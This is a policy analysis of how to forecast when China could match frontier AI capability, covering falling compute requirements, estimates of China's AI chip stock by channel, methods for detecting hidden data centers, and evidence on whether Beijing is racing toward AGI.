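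Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models what happens when the number of chips grows instead. The leader has agreed to pause, and a follower six months behind considers breaking the agreement. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. After 24 months, with compute doubling every six months, it would need only 5.74 months, although neither side's models have improved. Gan took the main inputs from a scenario, so the exact figures mean little, but any estimate of the time a rival needs to reach a fixed capability will shrink as the rival adds chips.

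The formula covers a single successful training run. Developers also use compute for experiments, partly because many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, and some large runs go wrong. The formula therefore gives a minimum time for a rival that already knows what to do, much as breakout time does for uranium enrichment.

### Whether frontier capability still needs frontier compute

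Defenders of compute as a measure reply that the falling requirement applies to capabilities that already exist. Leaders have used better methods to build stronger models, and have kept buying chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that each year better hardware multiplies effective compute by 1.5, larger budgets by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, for a combined increase of roughly tenfold. If a rival got every new method but no new chips, its effective compute would grow only threefold a year. It would eventually reach any fixed capability, but it would fall further behind the leader every year.

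*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which new algorithms help only developers with enough compute to exploit them, so capabilities stop improving when compute stops growing. GPT-5 is evidence against this, as is Ho's observation in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data explains the improvement. If so, a rival that is good at making data could get closer to the frontier than one would expect from its chips.

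The reply seems right about who will be first. Nobody has yet shown that a capability beyond today's best models is possible with a small fraction of the leaders' compute, so a country with few chips is unlikely to get there before them, barring an unexpected advance in methods. A follower should need at most roughly the compute used in the leader's training run, and it can match the leader's capability once the requirement falls to the amount it has. If the rates in the table held steady, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and no way to get more would wait ln(10)/ln(r) years, where r is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. The wait would be 25 months if the requirement fell threefold a year, 12 months at tenfold and under seven months at 60-fold.

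A government that fears being overtaken can learn a good deal from a rival's chips. If it fears one particular capability, it needs to know when a rival that is behind will reach it. That date depends on how fast the compute required for the capability falls, which is the rate researchers know least well.

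## Counting the chips a rival has

No inspectors count China's AI chips, so researchers estimate the number from company filings, indictments and news reports, and guess where those sources lack data. The fullest public attempt, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, covers chips acquired up to about the end of 2025 and sorts them by how Chinese companies got access to them. It converts different models to H100-equivalents (H100e), so a chip that performs a quarter as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 0.25 H100e.

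| Channel | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Only about 1.8 million of the total is inside China. ChinaTalk is confident that the total is right to within an order of magnitude but would be "shocked" if it were much more accurate than that. This margin of error is much wider than the range in the table.

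A day later ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, who worked backward from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Corvino also arrived at about 2.8 million, and the two analysts did not compare numbers until both had finished. The close agreement must be partly luck. Corvino's method relies on even more guesswork than the first, and Corvino acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel.

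A reader's comment under the first article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the estimate for chips inside China. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast, it equals only about 800,000.

### Legal imports

Legal imports are the easiest to count, because the sellers are public companies whose filings show roughly what went to China. Chinese buyers took about 200,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted them in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips, and sold about 237,000 of them before new rules stopped the sales. Its next Chinese model, the H20, had about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200. Chinese buyers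 bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, when the United States began requiring a license to export them.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency in charge of export controls, announced in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that it would now consider exports of the H200 chip to China case by case. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could permit up to a million chips. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million.

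Hardly any of the H200 chips that the US licensed for sale to China arrived. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July. The first came in August, and according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), most of each buyer's allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. Beijing was also holding back imports. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites reports that Beijing made some approvals conditional on buying Chinese chips.

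In November Nvidia said it would stop selling H200s in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Chip controls were still in dispute when the American and Chinese presidents met on November 19 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). A forecaster who had added a million chips to China's stock on the basis of the January rule would have overcounted by nearly a million.

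### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the compute inside the country, and the top of the interval would be more than half. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so the study estimates the total separately at each of those two points.

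The diversion estimate starts from a list of publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, or the equivalent of 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the compute. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, although the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia had located about 86,000.

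Epoch AI estimates that between half and all of the Supermicro chips went to China, and between none and all of the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips. It discounts the whole list to account for inaccurate reports, then divides by the share of smuggling it thinks has become known. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of that spread comes from the last step. The study assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25 percent of diversion, with an interval of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote has 10 to 60). Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so the figure leans on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A rough version of the sum shows how much depends on it. Three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the smaller cases, discounted by a fifth for bad reporting, leave about 150,000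 H100e:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The upper limit on sales is higher for April to July 2025, when the H20 was banned and the Financial Times found one seller that had sold almost $400 million worth of chips. The study then scales up the result to include chips that bypass these sellers, which it estimates at about 18 percent of smuggled chips. The resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

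Epoch AI combines the two sides with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the result. It averages the two sets of draws, with more weight on diversion. Epoch AI acknowledges that this narrows the interval and raises the median. The narrowing is justified only if the two estimates err independently, which is doubtful. Both rely on news reports, and some of the servers that the Financial Times saw on sale in 2025 may be the same ones that Supermicro's employees allegedly diverted.

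Two earlier estimates used similar simulations. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covered 2024, and ChinaTalk added 2025. Epoch AI compares them with its own, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses:

| Year and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
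| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |

The estimates differ more in H100 equivalents than in number of chips because they are based on different assumptions about which chip models were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, and a B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100 equivalents.

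The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI based its gray-market model on CNAS's model. They also change a lot when a new case appears. News of the Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median for that year was about eleven times that number.

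Customs records provide a check that doesn't require assuming a detection rate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would amount to about 180,000 H100e through Malaysia alone. Customs errors could explain some of the gap, but it still makes the lowest estimates harder to believe.

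Documents that name particular chips show far less of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or around a thousandth of Epoch AI's median at the same price. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. It says its figures almost certainly understate the trade. The documents identify some of the buyers, which the simulations cannot do, but provide very little information about the total.

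Better data would be hard to get. Grunewald and Fist note that the Bureau of Industry and Security had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and that Chinese law restricts what the bureau can investigate inside China. Researchers could trace American chips in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers collected the wreckage, but nobody is collecting hardware from Chinese data centers.

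### Chinese-made chips

ChinaTalk attributes 904,000 H100e to Chinese designers. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of these, from roughly 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C, and nine smaller companies supply the rest. This count is more reliable than the one for smuggled chips because it draws on company reports, but it is less certain that the chips perform as advertised.

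Forecasts of Chinese output have tended to be too low. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) cites figures from the market research firm IDC, reported by Reuters, that put Huawei's AI chip shipments at just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 alone. Kessler was forecasting production, though, and some of the chips shipped may have been made earlier. TSMC in Taiwan had also fabricated some of Huawei's chips, so the error about China's own factories may be smaller than it looks. An estimate of China's stock would still include chips with foreign-made parts.

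IFP's forecast from March 2026 also looks low. It put a million H200s at about four times what China could make that year, adjusted for computing power, which implies Chinese production of about 250,000 H100e. IDC puts Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 at 572,000 chips. Those would equal about 190,000 H100e if they all performed like the 910B, and 440,000 if they all performed like the faster 910C.

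Chinese output is hard to estimate partly because it depends on more than the factories that print the processors. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is memory chips stacked vertically so that data can reach the processor quickly, and advanced packaging to join the two. The scarcest of the three limits how many chips can be finished. The main makers of HBM are two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron. According to IFP, all three had sold their entire 2026 capacity. American export rules also cover HBM. SMIC's output therefore gives only an upper limit, and a shortage of memory could keep the number of finished chips well below it. The size of that gap depends on how much HBM Chinese companies stockpiled and how soon they can make their own, which are both hard to observe from abroad.

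IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, including 678,000 from Nvidia. The count excludes the banned B200 and B300, and H200 deliveries were still negligible, so the Nvidia chips were presumably weaker models. If they were equivalent to H20s, and the Chinese chips matched the models in ChinaTalk's count, the shipments would equal 400,000 to 740,000 H100e. China's domestic stock would then have grown by a fifth to two-fifths in six months, not counting smuggled chips.

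That is fast growth from a low base. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much total compute as Nvidia (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). Li reports that Chinese chips now make up more than half of China's market, but that developers still mostly train their best models on Nvidia chips (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, 2026).

### Chips rented abroad

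Until recently, a Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced chip could rent time on one in a foreign data center. ChinaTalk calls its estimate of this rented compute "the mother of all uncertainties." It lists known projects, such as a cluster that Oracle and TikTok's parent ByteDance have in Johor, Malaysia, assigns each a range, and multiplies the sum to allow for projects nobody has found. It also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

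*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. That is the upper limit on what Chinese companies could be renting. They clearly rent less, but the limit is nine times the central estimate, so it rules out very little.

On October 26, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article relaying the South China Morning Post, reported a forecast that China's rented compute would grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Three weeks later, the United States moved to stop these rentals with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies a significant volume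 of compute. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media. Most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a license, unless the recipient is American-owned.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the license threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. About 760 H100s in one data center or a linked group would reach it. At the 40 percent utilization assumed in earlier examples, those chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in under four months. Data centers already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license, so the rule's effect on China's total is not yet visible.

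The rule may also make the other channels harder to count. Tang and Tran warned in February that companies losing access to rented chips may buy hardware instead, including on the gray market. If they do, detection rates and vendor counts from 2025 will be a poor guide to 2027.

ChinaTalk doubts that China can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The reader who cited the government speech disputes this, and seems right. Training needs fast links between the chips in a cluster, but the engineers' distance from the cluster matters much less. Distance would be a serious obstacle to combining chips in Malaysia and China in a single run.

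### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

The H100e measures arithmetic speed, usually for 8-bit operations. The H20 is weak by this measure, although its large memory bandwidth arguably makes it better than the H100 at inference. The 1.5 million H20s in China count as only 224,000 H100e. If an analyst who cares about inference counted each H20 as one H100, China's total would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million.

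Counting in H100 equivalents probably overstates China's capacity for training. An H800 counts as a full H100 despite its slower connections to other chips, which matter when thousands of chips train one model. Tang and Tran write that the H200 is generally thought to beat Huawei's chips in software, in networking large clusters and in performance per watt, though the gap narrows when engineers tune a system closely to Chinese hardware. Nvidia does not service smuggled clusters, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

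Counts of chips sold also include some that are not running. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out, and the oldest A100s in its count date from 2020. New chips also take time to install. Epoch AI puts worldwide sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 but assumes that only 16 million were operating, because of a lag of about three months.

### From a stock to a date

The upper bound of Epoch AI's interval for smuggling is 5.5 times the lower bound. For China's total compute, the ratio is only 2.7, because errors in separate channels partly cancel. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's would raise the total by 7 percent.

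Even the wider range is narrow enough for a comparison between countries. IFP estimates that about 75 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, or roughly 15 million of the 20 million H100e. The highest figure in ChinaTalk's range for China is less than a third of the US figure. Satellite images also indicate a large gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the compute of the largest American one.

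Predicting a date requires a more accurate chip count. Suppose a rival has a fixed stock of chips and can reach a capability only once better methods lower the compute it requires. If that requirement falls threefold a year, a 5.5-fold uncertainty about the stock spreads the date over 19 months, and a 2.7-fold uncertainty spreads it over 11 months. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, the spreads are nine and five months. An analyst could reasonably name a year on that basis. But China's developers are only some months behind the American leaders, so the error from the chip count alone can be as large as the lag the forecast is meant to predict.

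The national chip stock may not limit a single training run. The illustrative 145-day run used 100,000 chips, less than 6 percent of even the lowest estimate for China. Whether any one developer could assemble that many depends on how the chips are divided among companies and uses. The total matters more directly when the feared capability, such as running millions of AI agents, needs very large numbers of chips at once. A fivefold error in the estimated stock would then cause a fivefold error in the estimated number of agents the rival can run.

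## Detecting data centers a rival hides

ChinaTalk estimates that about 1.8 million H100e are inside China, but that total does not show where they are. If enough of them were in a building nobody abroad had identified, China could train a model there without warning, which would be the AI version of sneak-out.

Whether the model could match the world's best depends largely on how big a site China could hide. The illustrative training run described earlier used 100,000 chips for 145 days. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that 100,000 H100s with their supporting equipment draw about 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes.

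### Radiation and heat

According to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), instruments can detect the radiation from nuclear material only within about 100 meters, and shielding easily blocks it. A house-sized building could hold enough material for hundreds of bombs, and the material needs almost no maintenance. Satellites would probably miss such a store, but they are much better at spotting the reactors and diffusion plants that make the material.

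Chips stored in a warehouse would be just as hard to find, but they can't train models while they are there. A working data center turns its electricity into heat, which it must remove for as long as it runs. In this respect it resembles the Soviet diffusion plant whose power supply the CIA worked out from a photograph.

A large AI data center also needs frequent repair. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many of the repairs are manual, such as reseating cables and cleaning optical connections. The need for these repairs is a large part of why Teague and colleagues think a rival is less likely to put a data center on the seabed than underground or in a disguised industrial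 building.

Unlike AI analysts, nuclear inspectors can reconstruct past production. The isotopes of impurities in an old reactor's graphite change as the reactor runs, and inspectors can use them to estimate its lifetime plutonium output, reportedly to within 2 percent. When South Africa gave up its six bombs, the IAEA used operating records to recalculate the enrichment plant's daily output. The result matched South Africa's declaration to within 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which is still close to a bomb's worth. Chips contain no comparable physical record of past training runs, so an analyst who misses a run while it is happening may never learn of it from the hardware.

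### What satellites can see

Cooling equipment is the best visible sign of a data center. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) combines satellite images with regulatory filings and a model that infers power from the cooling equipment. It puts the Nebraska site at 199,000 H100 equivalents and 237 megawatts, but offers only a guess about which part of Google uses it.

A hidden site would have no helpful filings. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and think it may be hard even to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. Infrared images may help, because a busy data center stays at about the same temperature day and night.

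Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable above about 10 megawatts, which they equate to 10,000 H100e. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building looks odd. Smaller sites are much less conspicuous:

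| Site | Power | Cooling equipment | Others with similar power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 data centers worldwide, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus large hospitals and cold stores |
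| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses in the United States alone |

The 10-megawatt detection limit rests on a single study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. In it, Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in the test and missed all the others, but the test included only four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a rival is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

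The limit also allows more compute as chips become more efficient. The Omaha site uses about 1.2 kilowatts per H100e, before cooling. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will hold 904,000 H100e and draw 395 megawatts, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. Ten megawatts would run about 8,000 H100e at today's rate and about 23,000 at the projected rate.

### Sales records and people

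Sales records cover far more chips than satellite images do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but identified the facilities housing only 15 percent. The other 85 percent are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could verify from public sources. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites below 100 megawatts "could add up to significant levels of AI compute."

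The records are less useful for China. Of the 4.5 million chips not traced to a company, Epoch AI could trace 1.12 million only as far as China. The rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would identify the owners of many of these chips and leave on the order of a million unaccounted for worldwide. They take this as a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

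That ceiling seems too low for a determined government. It holds only if a hidden cluster is built from chips with no known owner, but a government could take chips from a company whose total is public and install them somewhere else. Smuggled chips may also still be recorded under their first buyer.

Human sources may be the best way to find a hidden data center. The National Academies call human intelligence the surest way to find a hidden nuclear stockpile. The technician Mordechai Vanunu revealed Israel's weapons program, Iraq and North Korea had high-level defectors, and Soviet spies learned many of the Manhattan Project's technical details. A large AI project would also employ people who could expose it, such as researchers, electricians and repair staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that some of them might report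 a secret training run out of fear of what it would produce. But nobody can say how likely a leak is, and a small site employs fewer people who might talk.

### Why detection fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as dangerous models take less compute to train, finding hidden sites will become impossible before the other tasks needed to enforce an agreement. Inspectors at a declared data center can monitor every chip, even if a violation requires only a few. They can also track new chips from the factory, because few factories make them. But they have to find a hidden site by its cooling, power use or staff. A smaller site has less of all three, and more buildings resemble it.

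The argument is persuasive, and it points to a bigger problem for a forecaster than for a treaty inspector. Without a treaty, nobody is monitoring the rival's declared data centers or tracking the chips that leave its factories, so the forecaster depends heavily on the method that fails first.

How soon detection fails depends on how fast the compute needed to train a given model falls. At the threefold yearly rate used earlier, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000, near the satellite limit, after about 25 months. At the tenfold rate, it would reach that point after about 12 months. A hidden site could then reproduce a model that is one or two years old.

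A rival could also spread a training run over several sites. In distributed training, separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model and exchange updates only occasionally. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. According to the review, frontier training could within a decade become hard to detect physically if the technique keeps improving. It is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier.

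### Monitoring the power grid

A government can search its own territory much more closely than a satellite can. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examines how small a training site American utilities could find. The smallest has 16 H100s, the number the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. With cooling, it draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 homes, so it could hardly operate unnoticed in a house. It would also stand out among businesses, most of which use less power at night. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only six used electricity as steadily as a training site would.

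Utilities have found hidden electricity use on this scale before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they operated about 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its grid with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

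Chips on the premises of a large electricity user are harder to find, because the host's own demand masks theirs. Inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. If k of N possible hosts have hidden chips, the chance that n random inspections find at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − n/N)<sup>k</sup>

Parshall estimates that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over two years would take about 131 sites of 16 chips, and that about 235,000 American locations could each host one. If inspectors never missed chips in a building they visited, about 2,650 inspections a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within the two years. This is feasible, since American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. But a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take only 13 sites, and the same chance of finding one would require about 24,000 inspections a year. If small sites can be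 hidden inside much larger hosts than Parshall's main case allows, the two runs would require about 6,700 and 40,000 inspections a year.

These results do not help one country watch another from outside. Parshall assumes the meter data are trustworthy and excludes sites that generate their own power. Beijing could use the method to police Chinese companies, but Washington would need Beijing's data to use it on China.

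Power readings can also help show what a known data center is doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models what a meter at the facility would record. Training produces a regular rhythm in the power draw that inference does not. This method also requires a trusted meter at the site, and the electrical equipment between the chips and the meter can alter the signal.

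### The covert project in "AI 2040: Plan A"

The most detailed public estimate of a hidden project comes from "AI 2040: Plan A," a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centers. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, but it required an estimate of how much computing power China could hide if it cheated. It assumes that at the start of 2029 a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), or 0.25 percent of the world's roughly 200 million.

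Their uncertainty around that number is wide. They estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Out of 200 million H100e, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. *Introducing Plan A* (Scott Alexander, 2026) uses 1.5 percent, just above the top of the range.

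Under the plan, the covert project is expected to be slow because it has so little compute. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be used for AI research and development, 200 times what the covert project has. Governments would also steer developers toward progress through more chips instead of better algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, would leak to a covert project. Alexander reports an estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage.

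That figure is for a project trying to develop AI far beyond today's. By current standards, 500,000 H100e is a lot of compute, enough to finish the illustrative 145-day run in 29 days. A government worried about one particular capability could therefore have much less than a decade.

A project of that size would also be hard to hide in one place. At the two Omaha rates, it would draw roughly 220 to 600 megawatts before cooling, far above the satellite limit. In the scenario, new technology, such as lie detectors and ways to check AI work without revealing its secrets, makes the United States very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. The authors think the United States would very likely detect such a project even without this technology, but they are less sure.

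The team behind the plan admits that its members had different intuitions about covert projects, and it lists the subject among those that need more research. How much a covert project could achieve depends heavily on algorithms. The plan makes AI research public, so a major discovery would be immediately available to any covert project. Critics of the plan worry that someone will discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and Alexander accepts that in that case no agreement that relies on finding chips would work.

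## Whether a rival intends to race and concentrates its chips

Breakout time runs from the day a government decides to go ahead. For a bomb, the country's leaders give an order, and work with little civilian purpose follows, such as making a core and testing the explosives around it, which spies and inspectors know to look for. But the order may never come. Even when Iran was about a week away from having enough fissile material for a bomb, US intelligence judged that it was not building one.

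American agencies make their estimates conditional on a rival's intent. In its Annual Threat Assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote that Iran could use the space rockets it had developed before that year's war to build a long-range missile by 2035 "should Tehran decide to do so."

AI companies don't need such an order. Alibaba, for example, both rents out computing power and develops the Qwen models. Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that the company's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53 percent in a year, to about $9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its capital spending rose 60 percent, to $7.6 billion, and in November it launched a new flagship model. Customer demand is enough to explain all of this.

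A forecaster estimating when a Chinese developer will match today's best American model can assume that the work has already begun. A government decision would matter if Beijing wanted faster progress than the market would produce and ordered companies to pool their chips and researchers in one project.

### Two readings of China's aims

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave as its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as people. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." But the commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending an American effort, and contained no evidence of a Chinese one.

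*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, makes a better case that China is racing. The company judges that both countries "almost certainly" see leadership in the race to AGI as critical to their security, and it points to a 2017 Chinese government plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. But it also expects the spread of AI through the economy to decide who benefits most, and people who doubt that China is racing attribute a similar view to Beijing.

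On the other reading, Beijing wants AI mainly for economic growth and social control. The Wire China reported in September 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that the country's top leaders had not made it a national priority. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* cites an account that most delegates at the 2024 meeting of China's legislature saw AGI as a distant goal, although some had called for an AGI "moonshot" the year before.

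China's main AI policy, AI+, dates from August 2025 and promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese academic Gong Ke points out that the policy document never mentions AGI or chips. Gong thinks this is because the government puts more weight on adoption, not because it fails to grasp their importance. According to VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, the target is to integrate AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030.

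Beijing's limits on H200 imports are harder to dismiss than its policy documents, because they reduce China's access to computing power. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) explains the limits as a way to favor China's own chip industry. A government that expected AGI within a few years and wanted to get there first would presumably have taken every H200 it could get, while a government preparing for a contest of ten or twenty years might well have limited imports.

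### What changed in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek's R1 model brought AI more attention from China's leaders in early 2025. In its Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026, China said it would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document.

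The plan's brief mention of "exploring" AGI is a thin basis for inferring a race. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) explains that "exploring" implies no near-term date, and that the Chinese term does not necessarily have the connotations of the English "AGI." It also finds that the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while this one is about putting AI to productive use. The post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* (2026) notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and suggests that the planners probably do not understand what it would mean. They may equally have understood the idea and doubted it.

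Counting the plan's mentions of AI does not settle much either. VandeHei finds 52 and AI Safety in China finds 30, while Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI in Its New Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls its tone on AI "remarkably subdued." The planners used their strongest language for technological self-reliance, including "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in chips and other fields, but more chips would help China whether it wanted AGI or AI in every factory.

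Some Chinese developers are more ambitious than their government. Brookings treats DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions in an industry that talks little about AGI, but they may not be so exceptional. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports that leading figures from Alibaba, Tencent and the startups Zhipu and Moonshot spoke in January at a Beijing summit called AGI-Next. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training," according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

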